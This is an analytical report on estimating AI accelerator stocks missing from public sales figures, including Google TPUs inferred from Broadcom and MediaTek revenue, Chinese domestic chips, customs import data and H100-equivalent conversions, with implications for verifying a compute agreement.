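# Counting AI chips that are missing from sales records: in-house and Chinese domestic accelerators

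## Which AI chips are missing from ordinary sales records

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that companies install in data centres to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). These are merchant chips, meaning that Nvidia sells them to any buyer, and analysts can use its quarterly revenue reports to estimate how many it has shipped. Other companies design accelerators mainly for their own data centres. Google has the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon has Trainium, and Meta and Microsoft run smaller programmes. Most of these in-house chips are never sold, so there is no public sales total for them. In China, Huawei and a few smaller firms supply accelerators to Chinese customers, and only some of those sales appear in published accounts.

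Any estimate of how much AI computing power exists, or who holds it, has to include these chips, and there are many of them. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps open databases of AI hardware, puts shipments by the five largest designers at roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. Nvidia shipped only about half of them. Google shipped the second-largest number, mostly for its own use.

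### From design to data centre

An accelerator passes through several companies before anyone switches it on, and most of them leave some record of it.

A chip starts with its designer, such as Google, whose engineers set the overall architecture of the TPU. Outsiders can't count chips from a design, but launch dates help them work out which model the factory was making in a given quarter. Epoch AI finds that TPU production usually begins before or around the time Google announces a preview.

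Many in-house designers then hire a design partner, a firm that turns the architecture into a design a factory can build and arranges its manufacture. Google's partner is Broadcom, which does the physical design, places the manufacturing orders and sells the finished TPUs to Google. Amazon does more of this work itself through Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it bought, with support from Marvell and Alchip. The invoices for this step aren't public, but Broadcom reports its total AI chip revenue each quarter, which combines several customers and includes its networking products. Amazon's partners reportedly earn far less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from the TPU, so their accounts are a poorer guide.

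The order goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips, including those of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It prints many copies of a design onto a silicon disc called a wafer, and each copy, once separated, is called a die. The foundry knows how many wafers it started and how many dies worked. Outsiders estimate each customer's share from TSMC's own revenue figures and press reports of wafer prices.

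SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor die and is the most expensive part of the chip. They ship it to TSMC and record the sale. Epoch AI tracks HBM in dollars and processor silicon in wafers, so the two series need different conversions to get a number of chips.

Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory into one unit. TSMC's main process for this is called CoWoS. Almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, and Epoch AI uses this to trace them through customs records, as 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* for a Taiwanese news site. A chip bound for a data centre in Virginia or Finland has to cross a border, so someone has to file a customs entry for it.

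Server assemblers such as Dell and Supermicro build the packaged chips into machines. Chip vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which Epoch AI notes may be an assembler rather than the company that will use the chip. The sale can therefore be recorded well before the chip reaches that company, and installation can take weeks or months more. Sales figures also exclude stock that the vendor has not yet sold.

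At the data centre, the evidence consists of operators' statements about their fleets, satellite images of the buildings, and analysts' estimates of electricity use. A site typically draws about twice the combined rated power of its chips because servers, networks and cooling also use power, so a chip count based on electricity use has to allow for that overhead.

### Who sells, who buys, and where

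American in-house chips leave some of the same records as an ordinary sale. Google pays Broadcom for each TPU, so the two companies have records of the price and quantity, but nobody else can see them. The chips also usually come from Taiwan, so they often appear in customs records. But there is no public sale at a known price, so Epoch AI has to value a TPU at the estimated amount Google pays Broadcom. For an Nvidia chip, it can use reports of what customers paid.

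The label "in-house" fits the TPU less well than it once did. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported in 2025 that Google would begin selling TPU systems to outside customers, including Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with demand of at least a million TPUs. Google and Anthropic confirmed the deal that October. By September 2026, Broadcom was shipping Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, for Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* adds that Broadcom had closed an initial $35 billion in financing for a one-gigawatt Anthropic deployment and had started shipping OpenAI's first custom chip. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* describes a deal to supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts more TPU capacity from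 2027.

These arrangements produce announcements and loan agreements, which purely internal chips never did. While Google was the only direct customer, analysts could count every TPU shipped as owned by Google. From 2026, they have to subtract the TPUs that went to other buyers. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, regardless of who uses them.

Chinese domestic chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series and Cambricon's Siyuan series, are sold inside China, so the finished chips cross no border. How much the public can learn about these sales depends on the company. Cambricon is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, and its annual report for 2025 gives 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold across all its products. Epoch AI estimated from revenue shares that about 7,200 of the units sold were small chips for uses outside data centres, which leaves roughly 110,000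 accelerators. It has no such sales figure for Huawei, so it combines outside analysts' estimates, which disagree. Some of Huawei's components did cross a border, because until recently the company depended on imported memory and on processor dies from TSMC.

Chinese firms' in-house chips can be the hardest to see. If an internet company designs an accelerator, has a Chinese foundry make it and installs it in its own data centres, there may be no public sale or customs entry. Some of these designs have left traces abroad. Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom's Growth into 2026 and Beyond* (2025) reports that the industry believes ByteDance is one of Broadcom's custom-chip customers. If so, its orders are included in Broadcom's published revenue. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, said that a new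 American export rule closes loopholes through which Chinese companies had AI chips made at TSMC, Samsung and elsewhere. If the rule works and the orders move to foundries in China, outsiders will lose these foreign records.

Chips are missing from shipment records to different degrees. Even Nvidia's are partly missing, because the company does not regularly publish unit counts. Epoch AI derives them by dividing revenue by estimated prices. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company shipped three million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million, which is about 15% too low, even though Nvidia has the best public evidence of any company. Chinese chips are not always harder to count than American ones, since Cambricon publishes a unit total and Google does not.

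### The H100-equivalent

A plain count of chips says little about computing power, because accelerators differ so much in strength. Analysts therefore convert them into multiples of one widely used model, the Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI defines the H100-equivalent (H100e) by the number of 8-bit arithmetic operations that a chip can perform each second at its peak:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

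For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit figure instead.

Amazon said in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place. Each has about two-thirds of the H100's rated speed, so together they equal about 930,000 H100-equivalents. A seventh-generation TPU counts as 2.3 H100s. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 counts as only 0.26, so the 110,000 sold in 2025 equal about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

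The formula uses specifications on paper and ignores memory, the links between chips and software quality. Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Chips can compare quite differently when running models. In November 2026 the institute introduced an index of how many requests a chip could serve at once while a model works through long, many-step tasks. Nvidia's Blackwell chips held about 73% of the world's capacity on that index in mid-2026 but only 50% of its peak arithmetic, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt. But in a test with one model, Kimi K3, a recent Blackwell system reached about half the throughput that the index predicted.

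Totals in H100-equivalents also don't show how many physical chips an inspector would have to find. In the customs-based data that 何 describes, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but about 10% of the computing power. A country with many weak chips has more chips to hide and to inspect than its total in H100-equivalents suggests.

### How much is missing

The newest breakdown by owner is for the end of 2025. The table combines the shares in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) with Epoch's estimate of total sales. The TPU and Trainium2 shares and the Chinese total are calculated from those figures.

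| Holding at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| All leading AI chips | about 20 million | 100% |
| Google, all chips | about 5 million | about 25% |
| Google's TPUs alone | almost 4 million (range 3.1 to 4.5 million) | almost 20% |
| Amazon's Trainium2 | about 0.9 million | about 5% |
| Chinese owners, without smuggled chips | just over 1 million | just over 5% |

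The world total happens to resemble the number of physical chips, as stronger and weaker models roughly cancel out.

Google owns more AI computing power than any other single owner, and about four-fifths of it comes from its own TPUs, which a count based on merchant sales would miss. Nvidia supplies most of the computing power at Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, so Amazon's own Trainium chips make up less than half of its total. Even so, Trainium2 alone provides nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI attributes to all Chinese owners combined.

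The table is already out of date for TPUs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to two million H100s. That quarter's shipments equalled about half of the TPU fleet at the end of 2025, though some of these chips went to Anthropic.

China's total depends heavily on what is counted. The 5% covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei that Chinese companies bought legally or at home. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of these during 2025, at least by rated speed. The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median brings China's total to about 1.7 million. The institute's separate estimate from customs and production data gives China about 10% of the computing power acquired since 2022, but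 it covers a longer period and counts chips by where they ended up rather than who bought them.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher figure, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk elsewhere puts rented capacity at two-fifths of China's supply. Without it, the total is about 1.7 million, which matches Epoch AI's combined figure for legal and smuggled chips. The match gives both estimates some support, but it may partly reflect shared sources, and ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

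None of these totals includes Meta's own accelerators. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands, most of them probably old models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi and chips from several start-ups are also missing. Epoch AI thinks that everything it leaves out comes to less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, but says this estimate rests partly on fairly shallow research and on the likelihood that a large programme would have been noticed. The second reason is sound for a company trying to attract investors, but weaker for a Chinese firm with reasons to keep quiet. Ten per cent of the total would be about two million H100-equivalents, roughly twice the Chinese holding in the table.

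### Why an agreement would need a baseline inventory

If governments agreed to limit the AI computing power that each may hold, they would first need a baseline inventory of existing chips. Inspectors would then compare the chips they find in a country with its baseline plus recorded additions minus recorded retirements. Any chip missing from the baseline would also be missing from that total. A country that has 1.2 million H100-equivalents but declares one million could run the other 200,000 elsewhere for years while its factory records, customs entries and declared data centres all agree with one another. If inspectors found one of those chips, they could not easily tell whether the first count missed it or someone made it later in breach of the agreement, and the owner would naturally claim that the count missed it. Present estimates are too imprecise to settle such a dispute. The range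 for Google's TPUs alone spans 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than China's entire holding in Epoch AI's ownership figures. ChinaTalk makes a similar complaint about American export controls, arguing that without a credible count of China's chips, people can only guess whether the controls are working.

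## Estimating Google's TPUs from payments to Broadcom

Google's balance sheet has been little help in counting TPUs, because outside partners hold the chips until they ship. But most of what Broadcom earns from custom chips has come from Google, so Epoch AI works back from Broadcom's quarterly AI revenue to a number of chips:

Google's payments = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × share from custom chips × Google's share of custom chips

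Average price = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

Number of TPUs = Google's payments ÷ average price

Broadcom reports its AI chip revenue in its accounts, and its managers give the share from custom chips on calls with investors, usually as a round percentage. Epoch AI has to estimate Google's share of the custom-chip revenue, the production cost, and the gross margin, which is the part of the selling price left after the cost of production.

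### From Broadcom's revenue to Google's payments

Custom accelerators made up roughly 65 to 70% of Broadcom's AI revenue in its 2024 and 2025 financial years, and networking products made up the rest. Broadcom's AI revenue in financial year 2024 was $12.2 billion, so custom accelerators brought in about $8 to 8.5 billion that year.

Broadcom had only two main custom-chip customers that year, Google and Meta. Meta disclosed spending about $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion as Google's share.

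In 2025, Broadcom earned $20 billion from AI, including about $13 billion from custom chips. Epoch AI assumed that Google accounted for about 90% of the custom chip revenue, or $12 billion. It checked this against Google's capital spending, which rose by about 75% that year. If payments to Broadcom had grown at the same rate, they would have reached $12 to 13 billion. This is a loose check, since capital spending also covers buildings and Nvidia chips. Other analysts reached similar estimates of $11 to 13 billion, but they relied on much the same public statements.

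### What a TPU costs

Epoch AI estimates the production cost of each TPU model by adding up the costs of the processor die, the high-bandwidth memory, the advanced packaging, and a remainder that covers circuit boards, power delivery, assembly and testing. It then adds Broadcom's margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

The evidence for Broadcom's margin on custom chips is mostly indirect. In early 2024, Broadcom CEO Hock Tan said custom chips could earn margins similar to the whole company's, then around 75%. During 2025, Broadcom said they earned less than that. UBS estimated 55%. On a call in early 2026, Tan firmly rejected a suggestion that the margin was 45 to 50% and said it would be fairly consistent with the rest of Broadcom's chip business. Epoch AI interprets this as 60 to 65%. Its model uses a range of 50 to 65%, with 60% as the most likely value.

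The table gives the resulting prices for the last four TPU versions before the eighth generation. Those ending in "e" are cheaper and mainly for running AI models, while the v5p and v7 (Ironwood) are larger and suited to training.

| TPU | Production cost | Range of prices to Google | Median price | Outside estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | $3,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
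| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | $4,000 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | $8,000; $12,000; $13,000 |

The outside estimates for the three older models come from a single semiconductor research firm and agree closely with Epoch AI's. For the v7, the same firm estimated $8,000, while the news site The Information reported $12,000 and another analyst estimated $13,000. A given sum buys 50% more chips at $8,000 than at $12,000.

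The lower price is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. If a v7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make, selling it for $8,000 leaves a margin of only 31 to 43%, below even the range Tan rejected. Either the chip is much cheaper to produce than Epoch AI thinks, or the $8,000 figure is too low. That figure may be an early guess, since the firm made it when the chip was still called the v6p.

### Which TPU Broadcom was shipping

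A TPU v7 costs about three times as much as a v6e, so the average price depends on how many of each Broadcom delivered in a quarter. Neither Google nor Broadcom publishes these numbers, so Epoch AI infers the mix from launch dates, industry reporting and conversations with people who know the programme.

Those conversations suggest that TPU production lines tend to stop making one model and start the next with little overlap. Nvidia's factories, by contrast, may make two generations side by side for several quarters. For example, production of the v5e ended when production of the v6e began in late 2024. The cheaper chips and the training chips follow separate sequences, so one of each can be in production at the same time.

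Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range of possible values, then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws one value from each range and calculates a chip count. The headline estimate is the median result, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The interval covers only the errors that Epoch AI thought to include, and its width depends on ranges that people chose by judgement.

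### A worked example from early 2026

Before Broadcom's second financial quarter of 2026 ended, it had given guidance (its own forecast) of $10.7 billion in AI revenue. Management expected networking to account for about 40%. Epoch AI used these figures, with an 85% share for Google:

- Custom chips: $10.7 billion × 60% = $6.42 billion
- Google's TPUs: $6.42 billion × 85% = $5.46 billion

This sum covers a financial quarter, whereas the estimate is for January to March. Broadcom's financial year ends around the start of November, so January falls in its first quarter, and its second runs from early February to early May. Epoch AI interpolates between the two. If shipments are spread evenly, the calendar quarter gets about a third of the chips from Broadcom's first quarter and two-thirds of those from its second. Interpolation doesn't capture a sudden jump within a quarter, so if Broadcom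 shipped most of its second-quarter chips in April, some of them would be counted in February and March.

After this adjustment, the model gives 310,000 v7s and 131,000 v6es for the first calendar quarter, or 441,000 TPUs in all. The 90% interval is 261,000 to 628,000.

That interval is probably too wide. Its ends are the sums of the low and high ends for the two models (232,000 to 399,000 v7s and 29,000 to 229,000 v6es), which makes sense only if both counts are low together or high together. An error in the margin would move both counts in the same direction, but an error in the mix would move them in opposite directions, because money that Google spent on v7s was not available for v6es.

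The middle estimate has a different problem, which is that 310,000 v7s and 131,000 v6es would cost only about $4.3 billion at the median prices in the table, well short of $5.46 billion. The calendar adjustment explains part of the gap, since Broadcom's first-quarter AI revenue was only $8.4 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). About a third of that was networking. If Google's share was again 85%, it paid roughly $5.2 billion for January to March, which would buy about 540,000 chips in the same mix. Medians from a simulation don't have to multiply out exactly, but 540,000 is more than a fifth above the headline number.

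Using a forecast for the second quarter instead of the actual result introduced little error. Broadcom later reported $16.7 billion for its third quarter, up 54% from the second, according to the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る「AI計算資源」の主役交代* (2026). That puts the second quarter at about $10.8 billion, within about 1% of the guidance.

### How far the margin and the mix move the count

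For a fixed payment and production cost, the number of chips is proportional to one minus the margin. Suppose Google spent the whole $5.46 billion on v7s that cost $5,050 each to make, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range. The count then depends on the margin as follows:

| Broadcom's margin | Price of a v7 | Number of v7s |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10,100 | 541,000 |
| 60% | $12,625 | 432,000 |
| 65% | $14,429 | 378,000 |

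Going from the bottom to the top of the margin range therefore removes 30% of the chips.

An error in the assumed mix of TPU models can distort the estimate more. At median prices, $1 billion buys about 83,000 v7s or 244,000 v6es, so an analyst who placed the switch between the two models a quarter too early or too late could misjudge that quarter's shipments by a factor of up to three.

Changing the model's assumptions can affect estimated computing power much more than estimated chip numbers. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its model on expert advice, assuming faster switches to new TPU generations and a lower range for Broadcom's margin. Its estimate of total TPU computing power rose by 36%, while its estimate of the number of chips rose by about 5%. Newer chips are more powerful but also more expensive, so shifting spending towards them adds computing power without adding many units.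 The lower assumed margins offset some of the higher cost.

A baseline inventory's chip count can therefore look stable while its total in H100-equivalents is badly wrong. Evidence on the mix of TPU models may also get worse. *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months* (Lin, 2026) reports that Google is shortening the interval between TPU generations to six months. An error of one quarter in the timing of a switch would then affect half of a model's time as the newest chip.

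### The third quarter of 2026

Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, about 65% more than in the second, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Venkat Somala and Josh You, November 2026). That implies it shipped around 485,000 in the second quarter. The total computing power of the shipments doubled, growing faster than the number of chips because the newer chips were more powerful.

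The 800,000 chips amount to two million H100-equivalents, so the average TPU is equivalent to 2.5 H100s. A v7 is equivalent to only 2.3, so the shipments must have included a more powerful chip. CRN reported that Tan told investors Broadcom had begun production shipments of the TPU 8i, Google's new chip for running models.

The number of 8i chips this implies depends on the chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is used to calculate H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* gives the 8i a peak of 10.1 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) in 4-bit arithmetic. bin.ua's *Google показала TPU восьмого покоління з різким стрибком ефективності та обсягу памʼяті* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives a figure for a 1,152-chip system that works out to the same speed per chip, but in 8-bit arithmetic. If the Ukrainian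 report is right, an 8i equals about five H100s, and a small share of them would lift the average to 2.5. If 10.1 petaflops is the 4-bit speed and the 8-bit speed is half that, as is common, an 8i equals only about 2.5 H100s, and most of the shipments would have to be 8i chips. That seems unlikely for a chip that had only just entered production, although both of Epoch AI's totals are rounded.

Broadcom's accounts offer a rough check on the estimate of 800,000 TPUs. In its third financial quarter, which ended at the start of August, custom chips made up 73% of its $16.7 billion in AI revenue, or about $12.2 billion. At $12,000 each, 800,000 TPUs would account for $9.6 billion, or 79% of that, leaving a believable amount for Broadcom's other customers.

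The growth rate also fits this financial quarter better than the calendar quarter from July to September. If networking made up the expected 40% of AI revenue in Broadcom's second quarter, custom-chip revenue rose by almost 90% between its second and third. Between the second and third calendar quarters, the rise would be only about 40%, even counting Broadcom's forecast, reported by Constellation Research, of $21.7 billion in AI revenue for August to October. That seems too little to cover a 65% rise in TPU shipments that included more expensive chips. The "third quarter" may therefore be Broadcom's own, which ended in early August. If it is the calendar quarter, about two-thirds of the estimate rests on a revenue forecast, because Broadcom had not yet reported its August to October results when Epoch AI published the estimate.

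### More customers and whole racks

The method worked best when Google bought nearly all of Broadcom's custom chips. By December 2025 Broadcom had a fifth custom-chip customer, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, and Tan named Anthropic as the buyer of $10 billion worth of TPUs. By September 2026, Toyo Keizai counted six customers. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Tan described commitments to OpenAI and Meta in gigawatts of computing capacity, and gave a dollar figure, $6 billion of orders, for two customers he didn't name. An analyst can't work out from these disclosures how to divide a particular quarter's revenue among customers.

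Because Anthropic also buys TPUs, "Google's share" can now mean either Broadcom's TPU revenue from all buyers, which is needed to count how many TPUs exist, or only what Google pays, which is enough to count Google's own chips.

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, in addition to those it rents from Google. Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028* reports that Anthropic should become Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer in 2027, with five gigawatts of 8i chips that year and ten more in 2028. The share of TPUs going directly to Anthropic would probably have to rise well above a fifth for this to happen, unless Google moves much of its own buying away from Broadcom.

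Anthropic also pays a higher price. Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* describes an order of about 400,000 v7s for roughly $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. This is twice Epoch AI's price because Broadcom delivers these chips in complete racks, with the other equipment needed to run them. If a fifth of TPUs sell at $25,000 and the rest at $12,000, the average price is $14,600, and $9.6 billion buys about 660,000 TPUs. Pricing every chip at $12,000 would give a count of 800,000, which is 22% too high.

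Racks may also make it harder to separate custom-chip revenue from networking revenue, and the split between the two has varied even without them. Networking made up a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in its first quarter of 2026, an expected 40% in the second, and, if custom chips made up all the rest, 27% in the third. An analyst who assumed 40% again for the third quarter would have underestimated custom-chip revenue by 18%.

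These errors matter more as the sums grow. Broadcom expects about $115 billion in AI revenue in its 2027 financial year and about $230 billion in 2028, according to Business Standard's *Broadcom raises AI chip sales forecast to $115 billion by 2028* (2026). If TPUs made up half of the 2027 revenue at an average of $12,000 each, there would be about 4.8 million of them. An error of ten percentage points in their share of the revenue would change that count by nearly a million chips, more than Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026.

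Google has started selling TPU systems, so its accounts could help analysts estimate how many of the TPUs it bought from Broadcom went to other companies. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* reports that Google began delivering the systems to customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026 and was building up stock to sell. Google expects to book most of the revenue in 2027, so for a while customers will have TPUs that do not yet appear in its sales figures.

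### What MediaTek supplies

Google no longer gets all its TPUs through Broadcom. MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for smartphone chips, is now a second design partner. Jacobs, in *MediaTek is shifting from smartphone chips toward a billion-dollar bet*, reported that MediaTek had already helped design the input/output parts of the v7, which move data between the processor and the components around it. MediaTek is to deliver a chip of its own for the eighth generation.

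Public reports disagree about which TPU MediaTek is working on. bin.ua links the 8i to MediaTek and the training chip, the 8t, to Broadcom. ServerNews' *Заказы Google помогут MediaTek резко усилить позиции на рынке ИИ ASIC*, a Russian summary of Counterpoint Research's analysis, says MediaTek is working on the 8t. Tan's statement that Broadcom is shipping the 8i supports Counterpoint's version, because he was describing his own company's deliveries.

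According to Counterpoint, Google designs the main computing die of the 8t and MediaTek provides the input/output die. Google also buys the high-bandwidth memory directly, to avoid the 15 to 20% markup Broadcom charged when it bought the memory under the older arrangement. An analyst can't apply Broadcom's price to the 8t, because Google's payments to MediaTek exclude the memory, which is the most expensive component.

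MediaTek started shipping its first data-centre accelerator in September 2026 and, at the end of October, forecast $2.5 billion in fourth-quarter revenue from it, according to *联发科确认拿下第二家AI ASIC客户，预计2028年量产*, an article on the Chinese technology site 天极网. It also hoped for about $16 billion in 2027. The article names the customer as Google, but MediaTek itself mentions only a large American cloud company, according to 世界新聞網's *聯發科Q3締新猷 合併營收勁揚一成*, a Chinese-language news report.

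The September shipments don't show up in MediaTek's monthly sales, which fell almost 14% from August. MediaTek expects total revenue to rise from NT$168 billion in the third quarter to between NT$210 billion and NT$222 billion in the fourth. At roughly 30 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar, the $2.5 billion forecast for the accelerator is about NT$75 billion. That is more than the whole increase, so MediaTek must expect its other business to shrink. The accelerator forecast is therefore much more useful for estimating TPU income than the rise in total revenue, which would give too low a figure.

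Dividing MediaTek's $2.5 billion in revenue by the roughly 400,000 of these chips that Counterpoint expects it to ship in 2026 gives about $6,250 per chip, roughly half the price of a v7. At the v7's price of $12,000, the same revenue would cover only about 208,000 chips. The $6,250 seems too much for an input/output die alone, so MediaTek's revenue probably also covers the computing die and the packaging. *聯發科第3季營運超標 法人評估市場雜音創造進場契機*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, cites analysts who expect a gross margin of 38 to 39% on MediaTek's custom chips. That would put its cost at about $3,800 per chip.

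This price combines forecasts from two organisations, and an error in either would change it. If the price held through 2027, $16 billion would correspond to about 2.6 million TPUs that do not appear in Broadcom's revenue. Counterpoint expects shipments of the 8t and its successor to approach five million in 2028, although this depends partly on a new packaging process at Intel that MediaTek has yet to bring into mass production.

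MediaTek's figures will be harder to use once it starts producing chips for a second custom-chip customer, which it has confirmed but not named. Production is due to start in 2028. Analysts will then have to split MediaTek's revenue between customers, as they now do with Broadcom's. Google may also add Marvell as a supplier, since Business Standard mentions a recent custom-chip deal between the two companies.

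## What customs data show about in-house chips

TPUs and Trainium chips pass through customs even though nobody sells them on the open market. Both come from Taiwan, and an importer has to file an entry even for goods that go straight into its own data centre. The chips therefore appear in trade statistics, but outsiders can't pick them out from the many other computers and parts recorded there.

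### Where TPU and Trainium servers are built

After packaging, factories mount the chips on circuit boards, then put the boards into servers and the servers into racks. These steps often happen in different countries.

Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, builds TPU systems for Google. Its chief executive, Rob Mionis, called it a "preferred manufacturing partner" for these systems in January 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Celestica is a Massive Winner from Google’s CapEx Bonanza* (2026), which also reports that the company is expanding its factories in Texas and Thailand. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s Partners Are Beginning to Tilt Toward Google’s TPU Ecosystem*, relays a report that Foxconn will make the trays that hold the chips. AI Gossip (2026) posted a market rumour, which is weaker evidence, that the Taiwanese firm Inventec is building TPU servers at a new plant in Texas.

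Amazon was moving into volume production of Trainium3 servers in June 2026 with help from Taiwanese suppliers, according to DIGITIMES's *AWS Trainium 3 ramp set to boost Taiwan suppliers*. Wiwynn, a Taiwanese company, builds racks for Amazon. A route map in its *Supply Chain Topology* shows board production in Tainan, Taiwan, and Johor Bahru, Malaysia, and rack assembly in Mexico, Czechia and Johor Bahru. The map doesn't name Trainium, but a chip that took the longest of these routes to Virginia would go from Taiwan to Malaysia, then to Mexico, then to the United States. Wiwynn has also opened a plant near El Paso, Texas, which Amazon describes as its first American manufacturing site.

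### What a customs entry records

Importers classify goods with the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes. AI servers and their parts mostly fall under three of these codes: 8471.50 for processing units, including many servers; 8471.80 for other units of data-processing machines; and 8473.30 for computer parts and accessories, such as circuit boards. All three also include equipment unrelated to AI.

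A US customs entry gives the importer's name, the product code, the country of origin, the value, and usually a quantity or weight, but it doesn't have to give the chip model or the number of accelerators. The Census Bureau publishes only monthly totals for each product code and country, without the importers' names.

The published quantities count machines, and one machine may contain no accelerators or dozens of them. Amazon's largest Trainium3 system links up to 144 chips. The counts can therefore fall while computing power rises. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), an analysis by a technology industry association that opposes the tariffs, compares American imports of processing units from Mexico in 2019 and 2025. The number of units fell by 9%, while their average value rose three and a half times. In the first eight months of 2026, the number fell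 by 24% from a year earlier.

Trade records that name importers and products can reveal more. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, reports that the Singapore company Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. But C4ADS could count only chips named explicitly in the records, and it believes its findings almost certainly understate the number diverted to China. The same search would probably work less well for in-house chips. Nvidia's products have well-known names that buyers ask for, but a company importing its own boards may have no reason to describe them more specifically than as processing units.

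### From import values to computing power

In October 2026, Epoch AI published its AI Chip Imports explorer, an open database by Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz. It combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips ended up. The United States received 72% of the computing power added since 2022, and China received about 10%, including the chips it made itself.

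Turning trade values into computing power takes a calculation of roughly this form:

AI hardware kept in a country = imports under the relevant codes × share that is AI hardware − re-exports

Computing power added = AI hardware kept ÷ price per H100-equivalent + domestic production

Customs records show the value of imports, but analysts have to estimate the AI share and the price. Re-exports may not appear correctly in any country's records.

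The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* uses similar records to measure how AI spending affects trade. It adds up imports under the three codes without trying to remove ordinary computers. By the second quarter of 2025, world imports under these codes were about 2.7 times their early 2018 level, while imports of all goods had risen 36%. The Federal Reserve cautions that the codes may overstate AI trade because they include other products, or understate it because some AI hardware enters under other codes.

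Its monthly figures show how much raw import values differ from Epoch AI's result. The second and third rows of the table are calculated from these monthly figures.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, computing power added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Value of imports under the three codes, January 2022 to July 2025 | 33% | 24%, with Hong Kong |
| Increase over the 2022 average, January 2024 to July 2025 | 47% | 27%, with Hong Kong |

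The third row crudely removes ordinary computers by assuming that world imports of them stayed at the 2022 level and that everything above that level was AI hardware. This raises the American share considerably, but it is still well below 72%. Some of the remaining gap comes from the different dates, and some from differences between chips in computing power per dollar.

Re-exports probably explain much of the rest. Mexico's imports under the three codes rose from about $1.3 billion a month in 2022 to about $4 billion a month between May and July 2025. If a factory there puts imported boards into a server and sends it to Texas, the chips count as imports in both countries. China and Hong Kong also import parts for machines that they then export. In March 2025, their imports under the codes more than doubled in a month, to $18.7 billion. The codes alone can't show whether Chinese buyers were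 stockpiling accelerators or factories were buying ordinary parts.

### When two countries' records disagree

Every shipment between two countries should appear twice, as one country's export and the other's import. Comparing the two records gives some idea of how reliable the classification is.

In July 2025, the United States recorded $8.9 billion in imports from Taiwan under 8471.50, while Taiwan recorded $3.9 billion in exports to the United States under the same code. The totals for all three codes were much closer, at $12.9 billion and $13.3 billion. Over the first seven months of 2025, the three-code totals differed by less than 4%, even though Taiwan placed $32.7 billion of its exports under 8471.80 and American importers placed $8.8 billion there. The two countries seem to be reporting mostly the same goods under different codes. An analyst who relied on one code could therefore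 be wrong by a factor of almost four, and adding all three removes most of this error.

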